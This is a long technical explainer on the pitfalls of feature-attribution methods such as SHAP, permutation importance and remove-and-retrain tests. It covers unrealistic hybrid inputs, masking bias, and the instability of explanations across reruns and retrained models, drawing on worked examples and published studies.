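The path-dependent setting weights its averages by the number of training rows that went down each branch, which the model has stored. It accounts for correlations only partly, though it is sometimes mistaken for conditional SHAP. Suppose a tree splits on $x_1$ first and on $x_2$ below that. If $x_1$ is known and $x_2$ is missing, the method follows the branch that matches $x_1$ and averages over the training rows there, so it uses the information $x_1$ carries about $x_2$. If $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is missing, it averages over both branches of the first split in their overall proportions and ignores the information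 $x_2$ carries about $x_1$. The scores therefore depend on the order of the splits. On the drug-use data, Frye and colleagues found that this version roughly followed the marginal scores but gave more credit to the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on such features early.

If no tree splits on a feature, it gets 0 under either setting, so neither would credit $x_2$ when $f = x_1$. Users who want conditional scores need other software, such as the R package shapr from Aas and colleagues, and have to choose how it estimates the missing values. Someone who has only the finished chart should ask for the line of code that produced it and any background data it used.

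## Check whether the method queries the model on unrealistic inputs

Marginal SHAP suits questions about what the model relies on, but it scores each feature by running the model on rows that combine values from different people. When features are correlated, many of these rows describe people who could not exist, and the model's outputs for them still go into the score.

### How filling in makes impossible rows

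For example, a credit model might use two features, age and years of employment, to assess a 20-year-old applicant who has worked for 1 year. When only the applicant's age counts as known, marginal SHAP keeps the age at 20 and takes the years of employment from each of the five people in the background data in turn. When only employment counts as known, it keeps employment at 1 year and takes the age from each of those people.

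| Background row (age, years) | Hybrid row, age known | Hybrid row, employment known |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 2 | 20, 2 | 22, 1 |
| 31, 10 | 20, 10 | 31, 1 |
| 45, 20 | 20, 20 | 45, 1 |
| 52, 30 | 20, 30 | 52, 1 |
| 60, 38 | 20, 38 | 60, 1 |

If nobody starts work before 16, a 20-year-old has at most 4 years of employment. Four of the ten hybrid rows break this rule, including the 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. All four belong to the coalition that contains only age, so four of the five rows used to compute that coalition's average are impossible.

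Hybrid rows can be unrealistic because features such as age and employment are correlated. If the two were independent, every combination in the table would eventually appear in real data. The problem gets worse as the number of correlated features grows, because each hybrid row can then contain more unrealistic combinations.

Training barely constrains the model's output for such rows, because the training data has no examples of a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Training doesn't penalize an absurd output for such a row, and accuracy tests don't reveal it. The output depends on the type of model and on chance details of the training run.

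### Two features that are always equal

A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features that are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The model returns $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(1,1) = 1$, and these are the only two inputs it will receive in use. We want to explain its output for $(1,1)$.

| Known features | Rows the model runs on | $v$, marginal |
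|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) and (1,1) | $1/2$ |
| first only | (1,0) and (1,1) | $(f(1,0) + 1)/2$ |
| second only | (0,1) and (1,1) | $(f(0,1) + 1)/2$ |
| both | (1,1) | $1$ |

Averaging over the two orders gives the first feature

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{f(1,0)+1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \tfrac{f(0,1)+1}{2}\right] = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{f(1,0) - f(0,1)}{4}.$$

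The second feature gets the rest of the 1/2 total. So the split depends entirely on the model's outputs for two rows that never occur.

| $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | Score of first feature | Score of second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.75 | −1.25 |

The models in all four lines make the same prediction on every real input. The first is $f = x_1$, which uses only the first feature. The last is $f = 3x_1 - 3x_2 + x_1x_2$, and its chart would show two large contributions in opposite directions for a prediction that is only 0.5 above average. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that, for the same reason, someone can build a model whose explanations look harmless although its real decisions are not.

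The 1.75 is calculated correctly, because the last model does respond strongly when one feature changes and the other stays fixed. But this never happens in real cases, so a reader who uses the chart to understand how the model reached this decision will learn about behaviour that played no part in it.

Conditional SHAP avoids the impossible rows. Once one feature is known to be 1, the other must be 1 too, so $v$ is 1 for either feature alone. Each feature then gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$ in all four lines. These scores are stable, but they are the same whether the model reads only the first feature or only the second. No method that uses only real rows can distinguish these two models, because their outputs on those rows are identical.

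However, the sum is 0.5 in every line under both methods. If an analyst always keeps or replaces the two features together, no hybrid row separates them, so their joint score avoids this problem. For strongly correlated features in a larger model, the joint score is often the least misleading number to report, although it doesn't show which of the two matters.

### What happens when analysts shuffle a column

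Permutation importance, an older and common measure, has the same weakness. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each row gets another row's value, and records how much the model's average error rises. Every shuffled row is a hybrid of two real rows. If a medical model has columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces rows that describe pregnant men.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested how far this distorts the results. (A version published in 2021 has Zhou as a third author.) They simulated data with a known rule:

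$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one version of the data, all ten features were independent, and in the other, $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 rows, trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network, ranked the features by permutation importance, and repeated the procedure 50 times.

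With independent features, all three models gave the right order. With the correlation, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear model still got the order right. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

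A simpler simulation shows why. Here $y$ depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ follows $x_1$ closely, so nearly all rows lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Shuffling $x_2$ scatters them over the whole square. Some shuffled rows land near the corner where $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the right prediction for them is about 1. A random forest averages many decision trees, and each tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows that fall in the same final branch. No training rows lie near this corner, so the branch that covers it must include rows from farther away. In some trees, both features are high in those rows and the prediction is close to 1, while in others both are low and the prediction is close to 0. The forest's average is therefore somewhere in between. Because shuffling $x_2$ changes the forest's predictions, $x_2$ looks important although it has no effect on $y$.

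The neural networks failed in a less regular way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them and found that their predictions disagreed more the farther the inputs were from the diagonal. These erratic predictions raise the error after shuffling, which again makes the shuffled feature look important. The linear model did well because it extends a flat surface into the empty corners, and the true relationship was also linear.

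That protection is fragile. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 areas and record house values in thousands of dollars. The model explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Yet shuffling one column, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised its mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so always guessing the average would have given a much smaller error than the model's on the shuffled rows.

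SHAP scores for the same regression were no more sensible. For one entry with a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the property tax rate got a SHAP score of 448. Borgonovo and colleagues plotted all the predictions behind that score and found one of −1,000, which is a price of minus one million dollars. The random forest they trained on the same data was much less affected. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a price below the lowest one there, though it can still be wrong within that range.

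### Restricted shuffling and what it measures

Borgonovo and colleagues propose replacing free shuffling with shuffling that respects the other features. Their main method, GCMR, works as follows for years of employment:

1. Convert each column to a normal distribution by rank, so that the median becomes 0 and extreme values go into the tails.
2. Predict employment from the other features, and record by how much each person's actual value differs from the prediction.
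3. Shuffle only these differences, and add each one to the prediction for its new row.
4. Convert the result back to years.

A 20-year-old might then get the difference of a 50-year-old who has worked slightly longer than is usual at 50. The 20-year-old would end up with 2 years of employment instead of 30. The conversion by rank keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. If a Gaussian copula describes the correlations, the new rows follow exactly the same distribution as the real data. A second method, GKnock, creates knockoffs, which are artificial columns that imitate a feature's statistical relationship with the other features.

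In the housing regression, GCMR cut the importance of the zoning column from about 220 to 0.72 and that of the crime rate from about 95 to 0.65. The tax rate and access to highways moved to the top of the ranking, much as they did for the neural network. GKnock left the zoning column at 54, so the result depends heavily on the choice of remedy. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two indices based on accumulated local effects, which move a feature only a short way from its actual value. In the ten-feature simulation, one of these indices gave values and rankings far from the true ones.

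What counts as the truth needs some care, though. For a perfect model with squared error, free shuffling gives a feature with coefficient $\beta_j$ an importance of

$$2\beta_j^2 \operatorname{Var}(x_j),$$

which is 2 × 1 × 1/12, or 0.167, for $x_1$. Restricted shuffling replaces the variance with whatever the other features leave unexplained. At a correlation of 0.9 that is only about a fifth, and the importance of $x_1$ falls to 0.033. Borgonovo and colleagues take 0.033 as the correct answer, and both GCMR and GKnock came close to it for the linear model and the neural network, with more scatter for the forest. Hooker and Mentch, by contrast, first judged the models by whether $x_1$ came out level with $x_3$, as the coefficients say it should.

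Both standards are reasonable, but they measure different things. The restricted figure measures what a feature adds that no other feature could supply. It is 0 for each of the two features that are always equal, because once one is known, the other has no variation left to shuffle. An analyst who dropped both features because of those zeros would ruin the model's predictions.

Hooker and Mentch also recommend restricted shuffling, or retraining the model after either dropping the feature or shuffling it. In their simulation, all three methods ranked the features similarly and reduced the importance of correlated features in the same way. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after shuffling and retraining, probably because the data also include a "feels like" temperature that can replace it. Retraining requires an extra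 model for each feature, while restricted shuffling requires a model of how the features depend on each other. To see what a correlated pair contributes, Hooker and Mentch advise removing both features and retraining.

### Checks for an explanation of tabular data

Someone who has the model and the background data can measure how much of this applies to a particular chart. The first job is to get hold of the hybrid rows. Kernel SHAP passes them to the prediction function, which the analyst can wrap so that it saves every row it receives. TreeSHAP does the equivalent calculation inside the trees, so the analyst has to generate a sample:

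```python
size = rng.integers(1, d)   # number of known features
known = rng.choice(d, size, replace=False)
row = background[rng.integers(len)].copy()
row[known] = x[known]
```

Each size from 1 to $d-1$ is equally likely here, which matches the weights in the Shapley formula. A few thousand rows are enough.

**One check is to count the rows that break a rule.** Some rules are common knowledge, such as the limit on years of employment, or that systolic blood pressure is higher than diastolic. Others can be found in the data. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) searches for columns that determine other columns. For example, age determines "life stage" if every age occurs with only one life stage. It also looks for conditional limits, such as which currencies can occur in which region, and for groups of columns in which only one can be 1. A person should read through the rules found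 this way before using them, because in a small table a column with few repeated values, such as exact income, will seem to determine every other column.

A row can be unrealistic without breaking any rule, so it helps to measure its distance to the nearest real row. For the small table above, we first divide each feature by its standard deviation (about 13.8 years for age and 13.0 for employment). The 20-year-old with 30 years of employment is then 1.73 units from the nearest real person. The 60-year-old with 1 year of employment is possible, but is even further away, at 1.82 units. These distances are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart real rows are. In this table, every real person is within 0.92 units of another.

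With many features, a classifier can detect unrealistic inputs. In *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained one to tell real rows from artificial ones and counted a row as out-of-distribution if its score for being real was below 0.3. They compared four ways of filling in missing features, using bicycle rental records and census income data.

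| Source of the missing values | Bicycle rentals | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| background rows (marginal SHAP) | 53.8% | 44.8% |
| one fixed reference row | 66.6% | 75.6% |
| each feature from a different row | 75.7% | 69.0% |
| any value in the range, with equal chance | 86.6% | 90.1% |

About half of the rows used to compute an ordinary marginal SHAP score looked unrealistic, and the popular shortcut of using a single reference row raised that share. The percentages depend on the 0.3 threshold, so an analyst who repeats the test should also report how many real rows held out from the classifier's training fall below it.

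**Checking the model's predictions on these rows** takes a minute and would have immediately exposed the problem with the housing regression. If predictions range from 5 to 50 on real rows but reach −1,000 on hybrid rows, the scores are worthless. Predictions in the normal range are reassuring but less conclusive, because the forest in the simulation was wrong without ever leaving that range.

An analyst can restrict the background data to training rows near the case, recompute the scores, and check whether the same features stay at the top and keep their signs. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives a simple method, which takes each coalition's missing values only from the $k$ training rows closest to the case on the known features. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses a simpler variant for a related score that also relies on hybrid rows. It takes the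 replacement values from the training rows nearest to the case, but measures distance only on the two features most correlated with the one being scored, so it needs one search per feature instead of one per coalition. Oh keeps ordinary background rows as the default and uses the nearby rows as a comparison.

If the two versions agree, the unrealistic rows probably did little harm. If they disagree, it is tempting to trust the restricted one, but that can be a mistake. Suppose the credit model is simply 40 minus the years of employment and ignores age. For the 20-year-old, the output is 39 and the average over the five background rows is 20. Marginal SHAP gives employment 19 and age 0. Now restrict the filling to the nearest person, who is 22 and has worked for 2 years. Knowing only the applicant's age then gives an output of 38, and the scores become

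$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(38 - 20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(39 - 39) = 9, \qquad \phi_{\text{employment}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(39 - 20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(39 - 38) = 10.$$

Age now gets nearly half the credit because restricting the background data makes marginal SHAP approximate conditional SHAP. In this example, predictions on both the hybrid and real rows range from 2 to 39, so there was nothing wrong with the first pair of scores.

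The same caution applies to the main example of Lee and colleagues. A lender refuses a 35-year-old whose life stage is "middle", and Kernel SHAP ranks life stage as the top reason, with a score of +0.23. Some of the rows behind that score combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older". When Lee and colleagues make age determine life stage, the life-stage score drops to exactly 0 and age becomes the top reason. They regard the first result as an artefact, and it does depend on impossible combinations of age and life stage. But the model may still use the life-stage column, which readers couldn't tell from a score of 0. It would be safer to report age and life stage together as the reason than to rely on either result.

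Restricting the rows too tightly also brings back a weakness of conditional SHAP: the average may be based on very few rows. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model $f = 10x_2$ with two independent features. In a sample of 100 rows, the case to explain is the only one with $x_1 = 5$. The average over rows with $x_1 = 5$ is therefore just that case's own output of 10, so $x_1$ seems to reveal the whole prediction and gets a score of 5 when it should get 0. More elaborate estimates can fail in the same way. Frye and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict the first model's output from any subset of the features. When Zhao and colleagues added a column of pure noise that took values near 10 once in a thousand rows, this method gave the noise high scores in those rare cases.

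### Deleted words and blanked patches

Text and images have no obvious background rows, so explanation software usually deletes words, replaces them with a placeholder, or paints parts of the picture black or grey. A photograph with forty black squares is at least as unrealistic an input as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) notes that if a classifier outputs "dog" whenever an image has many black pixels, this will affect the explanation of every picture of a dog.

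In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour and left the tumour visible, the model's answer changed to "healthy". An explanation built from such answers would attribute the diagnosis to the irrelevant patches.

To measure this bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. If $q_c$ is the share of intact images that the model puts in class $c$ and $p_c$ is the share of masked ones, the bias is $\sum_c p_c \ln(p_c/q_c)$. It is 0 if the shares stay the same. If the model finds tumours in half of the intact scans but only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. The test is fair only if the masks leave the important region visible, since "healthy" is a reasonable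 prediction when the tumour is hidden.

The type of model also matters. Convolutional networks process an image as a continuous grid, so any removed region has to be filled with something. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and can run with some of them missing. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), transformers still classified images correctly with patches missing, while a convolutional network misclassified the versions with patches blacked out. The tumour model was also a transformer, but its patches were blacked out rather than removed.

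Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a small linear correction to its outputs, which takes little computation. They fit the correction so that the answer for a masked input matches the answer for the intact one. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though not on the brain scans. One drawback is that the explanation then describes the corrected model, which may not be the one that made the decision. Another is that the correction is fitted to reproduce the original answer even when the mask hides the real evidence.

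For text, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that replacing words with unfamiliar inputs can make an explanation largely reflect chance, when readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. For example, a model might learn to label single words as positive or negative, and the software might explain each label by swapping the word for a placeholder that never occurred in training. The model's output for the placeholder then depends mostly on its starting weights and the random seed. If that output is 0.9 in one training run and 0.2 in another, a word that scores 0.95 in both gets an importance of 0.05 or 0.75. This problem differs from the common objection that nobody can tell whether a prediction changed because information was missing or because the input was strange.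 Hase and colleagues reply to that objection that, for a given trained model, replacing the word clearly caused the change.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least with placeholders and with blocking the model's attention to the removed words. Replacing the words' internal representations with zeros was up to 10 points worse. Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it was the most realistic option. One possible reason is that a likely word can add false evidence. For example, the other model could replace "dreadful" in a film review with "wonderful".

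A better solution was to train the models on incomplete texts from the start. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it by 0.7 points on complete ones. A developer can plan for this before training, but it doesn't help someone explain a decision that an existing model has already made, because retraining produces a different model.

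### Removing features and retraining

Many papers test explanations by deleting the features with the highest scores and checking whether the model gets worse. This test has the same problem as the explanations, since any model may get worse on damaged inputs. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held plenty of information, and most of the drop came from the images being unlike those the first network had trained on.

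The remove and retrain (ROAR) test deletes the pixels that an explanation method scores highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. If the method picked out the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than after random deletion. Three widely used methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than random deletion.

Later work suggests that the test itself was partly responsible for this result. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) points out that deleting the pixels with the highest scores first leaves the strongly negative ones in place. A pixel that counts against "cat" because it also suggests "dog" still contains part of an animal, and the new network learns to use it. When Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the score, ignoring its sign,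 deletion guided by Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy by 6% more than random deletion. The new network can also learn from the shape of the deleted area. If the explanation of every bird picture leads to a bird-shaped hole, the network can use the hole to identify the bird. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem and an earlier remedy, which fills the hole with noisy values blended from the surrounding pixels.

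Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, and the test needs an explanation for every training image too. Cai and colleagues reduce the computation by keeping the top-scoring features instead of deleting them, and by adjusting only the last layer of the existing network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, their method is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the original model because the other layers do not change.

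Even a flawless version of the test would judge an explanation method by its average performance over thousands of cases, so it could help a lender choose software but could not confirm the reasons in Alice's letter. Redundant features also remain a problem. If a model uses only the first of two features that are always equal, SHAP is right to give that feature all the credit. But if that feature is deleted and the model retrained, the new model uses the second feature and performs just as well, so the test marks the correct explanation as a failure.

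## Repeat the explanation and retrain the model

Running the same software twice can put different features at the top, because most SHAP software draws random samples and most models are trained with some randomness. The meaning of a changed ranking depends on which source of randomness caused it, so an analyst should vary one source at a time.

### What to change and what to hold fixed

| Change | Hold fixed | What different scores mean |
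|---|---|---|
| the random seed for drawing coalitions or orders | model, background rows | estimation error |
| the background rows | model | another comparison group, or sampling error if both sets of rows stand for the same population |
| the model, by retraining it | training settings, background rows | the new model may really rely on other features |

In the risk model from the first section, $f = 4a + 2b + 2ab$, the missed payment scored 2.75 and the job change 1.75. If the software estimates these scores from random orders of the inputs, each order credits the missed payment with either 2.5 or 3, so a run that draws a single order is off by 0.25. With 100 orders, the typical error falls to 0.025, and drawing more orders reduces this kind of error further.

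Drawing new background rows can distort the scores more. Suppose the software draws ten applicants from the same population, and by chance seven of them have missed a payment, four have changed jobs and three have done both. The missed payment now gets 1.6 and the job change 2.2, so their order reverses. These scores are exact as a comparison with those ten people but poor as a comparison with all applicants, and a larger sample would fix that. If the analyst deliberately switches to another comparison group, more sampling won't restore the old scores, because the applicant is now being compared with different people.

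Retraining can change the model itself. If two features are always equal, one training run might produce $f = x_1$ and the next $f = x_2$. Marginal SHAP gives the features 0.5 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 0.5 for the second, and each explanation is correct for its model.

Fixing the random seed makes a run reproducible but no more accurate, and it hides the variation from anyone who doesn't change the seed.

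### Reruns on the same model

Hwang and colleagues used one random seed for training and another for choosing background rows, so they could vary each separately. They used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 census records, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). The models were decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network, including the FT-Transformer, which is designed for tables. They explained every test case five times, using 100 background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

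Retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. This makes sense, since many different models can fit a few hundred rows well.

For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, two runs on the same model and borrower had different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons. With ten features, Kernel SHAP could use every coalition, so this disagreement came from the background rows alone. On German Credit and Diabetes, the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. Alice's data come from German Credit, so it was unusual for two of her runs to share no top-three feature. Her 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, of which Kernel SHAP drew at most 1,024, so the sampling of coalitions and of background rows may both have contributed.

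Euclidean distance, a common measure of stability, did not detect these changes. It squares the change in each score, adds up the squares and takes the square root of the total. Suppose one run scores six features at 0.031, 0.030, 0.029, 0.028, 0.027 and 0.026, and the next run gives them the same scores in reverse order. The top three features are all different, but the distance is only 0.008.

To judge whether a difference is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with differences between random explanations. For score sizes, they split a total of 0.4 among the features at random, giving most of it to a leading group. For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which makes small random changes to one order. At a setting of 0.4, an order with one neighbouring pair swapped is 0.4 times as likely as the original, and one that needs two such swaps is 0.16 times as likely. They tried several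 settings and used the lowest average difference as the threshold.

The share of comparisons above the threshold for Euclidean distance rounded to 0% everywhere. For the top three features of the FT-Transformer, the share was 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

Neither threshold works very well. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit got into serious arrears, so if the model gives someone a risk of 3%, their SHAP scores add up to only about −0.04. Features with scores that small can be completely reordered without coming near the distance threshold, which is about 0.12 for ten features. The ranking threshold is so low that any change in the membership of the top three exceeds it. Even at the mildest setting, two rankings of ten features from the Mallows model differ in their top three about 57% of the time, so the 49% doesn't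 mean that SHAP did worse than the random model. The simple count of changed leading features is easier to interpret and needs no baseline.

Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). Feature rankings generally varied more for the uncertain predictions, but many confident ones also had unstable rankings. On Give Me Some Credit, the confident predictions were less stable than the uncertain ones for several types of model. A likely reason is that when a prediction is close to the average, there is little to divide among the features, so small errors are enough to reorder them.

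The background sample can be replaced with a summary of the training data, such as 100 typical points found by k-means clustering. Explanations based on these points hardly changed between runs, but they often disagreed with explanations that used the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data version in 89% of comparisons with k-means and in 6% with ordinary random rows. The k-means scores were stable because each run used nearly the same summary, even though that summary was not equivalent to the full data. Stability therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. A program that named income as the main reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable, whatever the model had used. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stability index as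 a complement to checks of faithfulness.

Rerunning the explanation for a single applicant takes little time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once each, or roughly 10 seconds per borrower. At that rate, ten runs with new background rows would take less than two minutes. If the leading features change between runs, the analyst should use more background rows and coalitions until the ranking settles, or treat those features as tied.

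### What retraining changes

Retraining with a new seed doesn't always produce a different model. XGBoost uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another and fits each to the errors that the earlier trees left. If every tree is trained on all rows and columns, the seed has no effect. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 such models and got 50 identical rankings. For the test to be informative, the analyst has to train each tree on a random part of the data or each model on a different sample of rows.

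The cases being explained should stay the same too. Caraker and colleagues used a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements, which form 435 pairs. They ranked the measurements by importance, meaning the average absolute SHAP score over many cases, and called a pair unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. They found 162 unstable pairs when they changed the test cases along with the model, and 102 when they kept the test cases the same.

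They also checked how much of the variation came from SHAP's own sampling. They repeated Kernel SHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network, with a new sample of 50 background rows each time, and 11% of the pairs were unstable. With 200 rows, 4% were unstable. When they retrained the network instead, 87% were unstable, so retraining was the larger source of variation here, as in Hwang and colleagues' small datasets. But averaging over many cases smooths out sampling noise, so an explanation of one person's result would be noisier than the 11% suggests.

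Part of the instability in boosted trees comes from how they are trained. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, a tiny numerical difference decides which one the first tree splits on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the remaining errors then make later trees favour the same feature. They tested this on groups of five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, one feature's share of the group's importance grew. The share stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over separately trained models and averaged the scores. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of any method they tried, so training a bigger model does not solve the problem.

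The random weights a neural network starts from can also affect its explanations. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, or only dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They compared attributions for cases that two networks had put in the same class. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally led to the least overlap between the top features. Their attribution methods did not include SHAP, but the result suggests that reshuffling the training data without changing the starting weights is not an adequate test of a network's stability.

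### Why no ranking fits every model

*The Attribution Impossibility* gets its title from a short proof. Caraker and colleagues consider three things that people might want from a ranking of features:

- **Faithful:** if one feature is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

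Suppose income is more important than debt-to-income ratio in model A and less important in model B. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say income. If the ranking is stable, income is also higher for model B. But a ranking faithful to model B must put debt-to-income ratio higher, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

The proof requires only that both orders occur, so it doesn't depend on SHAP or trees. Both orders are sure to occur when two features play interchangeable roles in the data. If a model relies more on one of them, swapping its two input columns gives a model that is just as accurate on average and has the opposite ranking. If the training procedure treats the two columns alike, each order is equally likely.

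Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable, although the paper's subtitle says that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity". In data on 32,581 loans from LendingClub, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and none of the correlated pairs was unstable. It is less clear how different two features must be for their order to be stable. Caraker and colleagues report two simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, but the order flipped 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

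The theorem still allows an explanation for Alice. The lender used one particular model to refuse her, and a ranking can be both faithful to that model and complete. But the ranking can't also hold for the other models that the lender might have trained. The theorem therefore limits broader claims based on one trained model, such as "income is the most important predictor of default".

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. Of these datasets, 71 had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if any such pair changed order in more than 10% of its models, and 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

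The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but it doesn't show that 68% of published top features are arbitrary. A dataset counts as unstable even if the only features that trade places are the 40th and 41st. Datasets with many features also have many more pairs, so at least one pair is more likely to be counted as unstable by chance. With 20 models, a pair is counted after three reversals, and a pair with a true reversal rate of only 5% has about an 8% chance of reaching three. Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will miss some unstable pairs, but they don't mention that chance reversals can also make the figure too high.

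### Results that depend on how trees split

Caraker and colleagues also predict how unequally boosted trees treat two correlated features. If the correlation is $\rho$, the feature that is picked first should be

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as important as the other. This formula rests on two assumptions about trees. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. The other is that the feature picked first gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ of the splits in a model with $T$ trees, and each correlated feature gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$.

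The uncorrected formula greatly overstates the effect. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the ratio of splits in the simulations was 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 for trees three levels deep and 1.90 for trees six levels deep. A correction fitted to the data brings the formula close to the simulated result for trees with a single split. Importance per split also varied considerably from model to model.

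Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, using the Lean language. The check confirms that the formula follows from the assumptions, but the simulations show that real trees don't match those assumptions closely. The impossibility result doesn't depend on these assumptions, and neither does the survey, which counted reversals.

### Averaging over models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models separately and averaging their SHAP scores. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings and limits each tree to between 10% and 50% of the features. It drops the less accurate models, selects up to 30 that use the features in different ways, and averages their marginal SHAP scores.

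Most of the benefit comes from averaging over models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the usual method of explaining the single best model gave an agreement of 0.958 between rankings from repeated runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both DASH and plain averaging over models that differed only in their seeds raised this to about 0.977. The gain was much larger on the breast tumour data, where agreement rose from 0.376 to 0.925 with DASH and to about 0.86 with plain averaging.

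Some pairs need far more than 25 models. The two least stable tumour measurements, perimeter and area, changed order in 44.8% of comparisons between single models and in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report 0% for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models in total. If they drew them without replacement, every average used the same 50 models, so the order could not change. By their formula, this pair needs about 120 models to bring the reversal rate down to 5%.

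Averaging also makes the explanation describe a group of models rather than any one of them. For the two models $x_1$ and $x_2$, the average scores are 0.25 and 0.25, although each model uses only one feature. In a simulated lending test with several correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants would get a different top reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave each applicant one consistent top reason, but if the lender used only one of those models, that reason could be a feature the model ignored.

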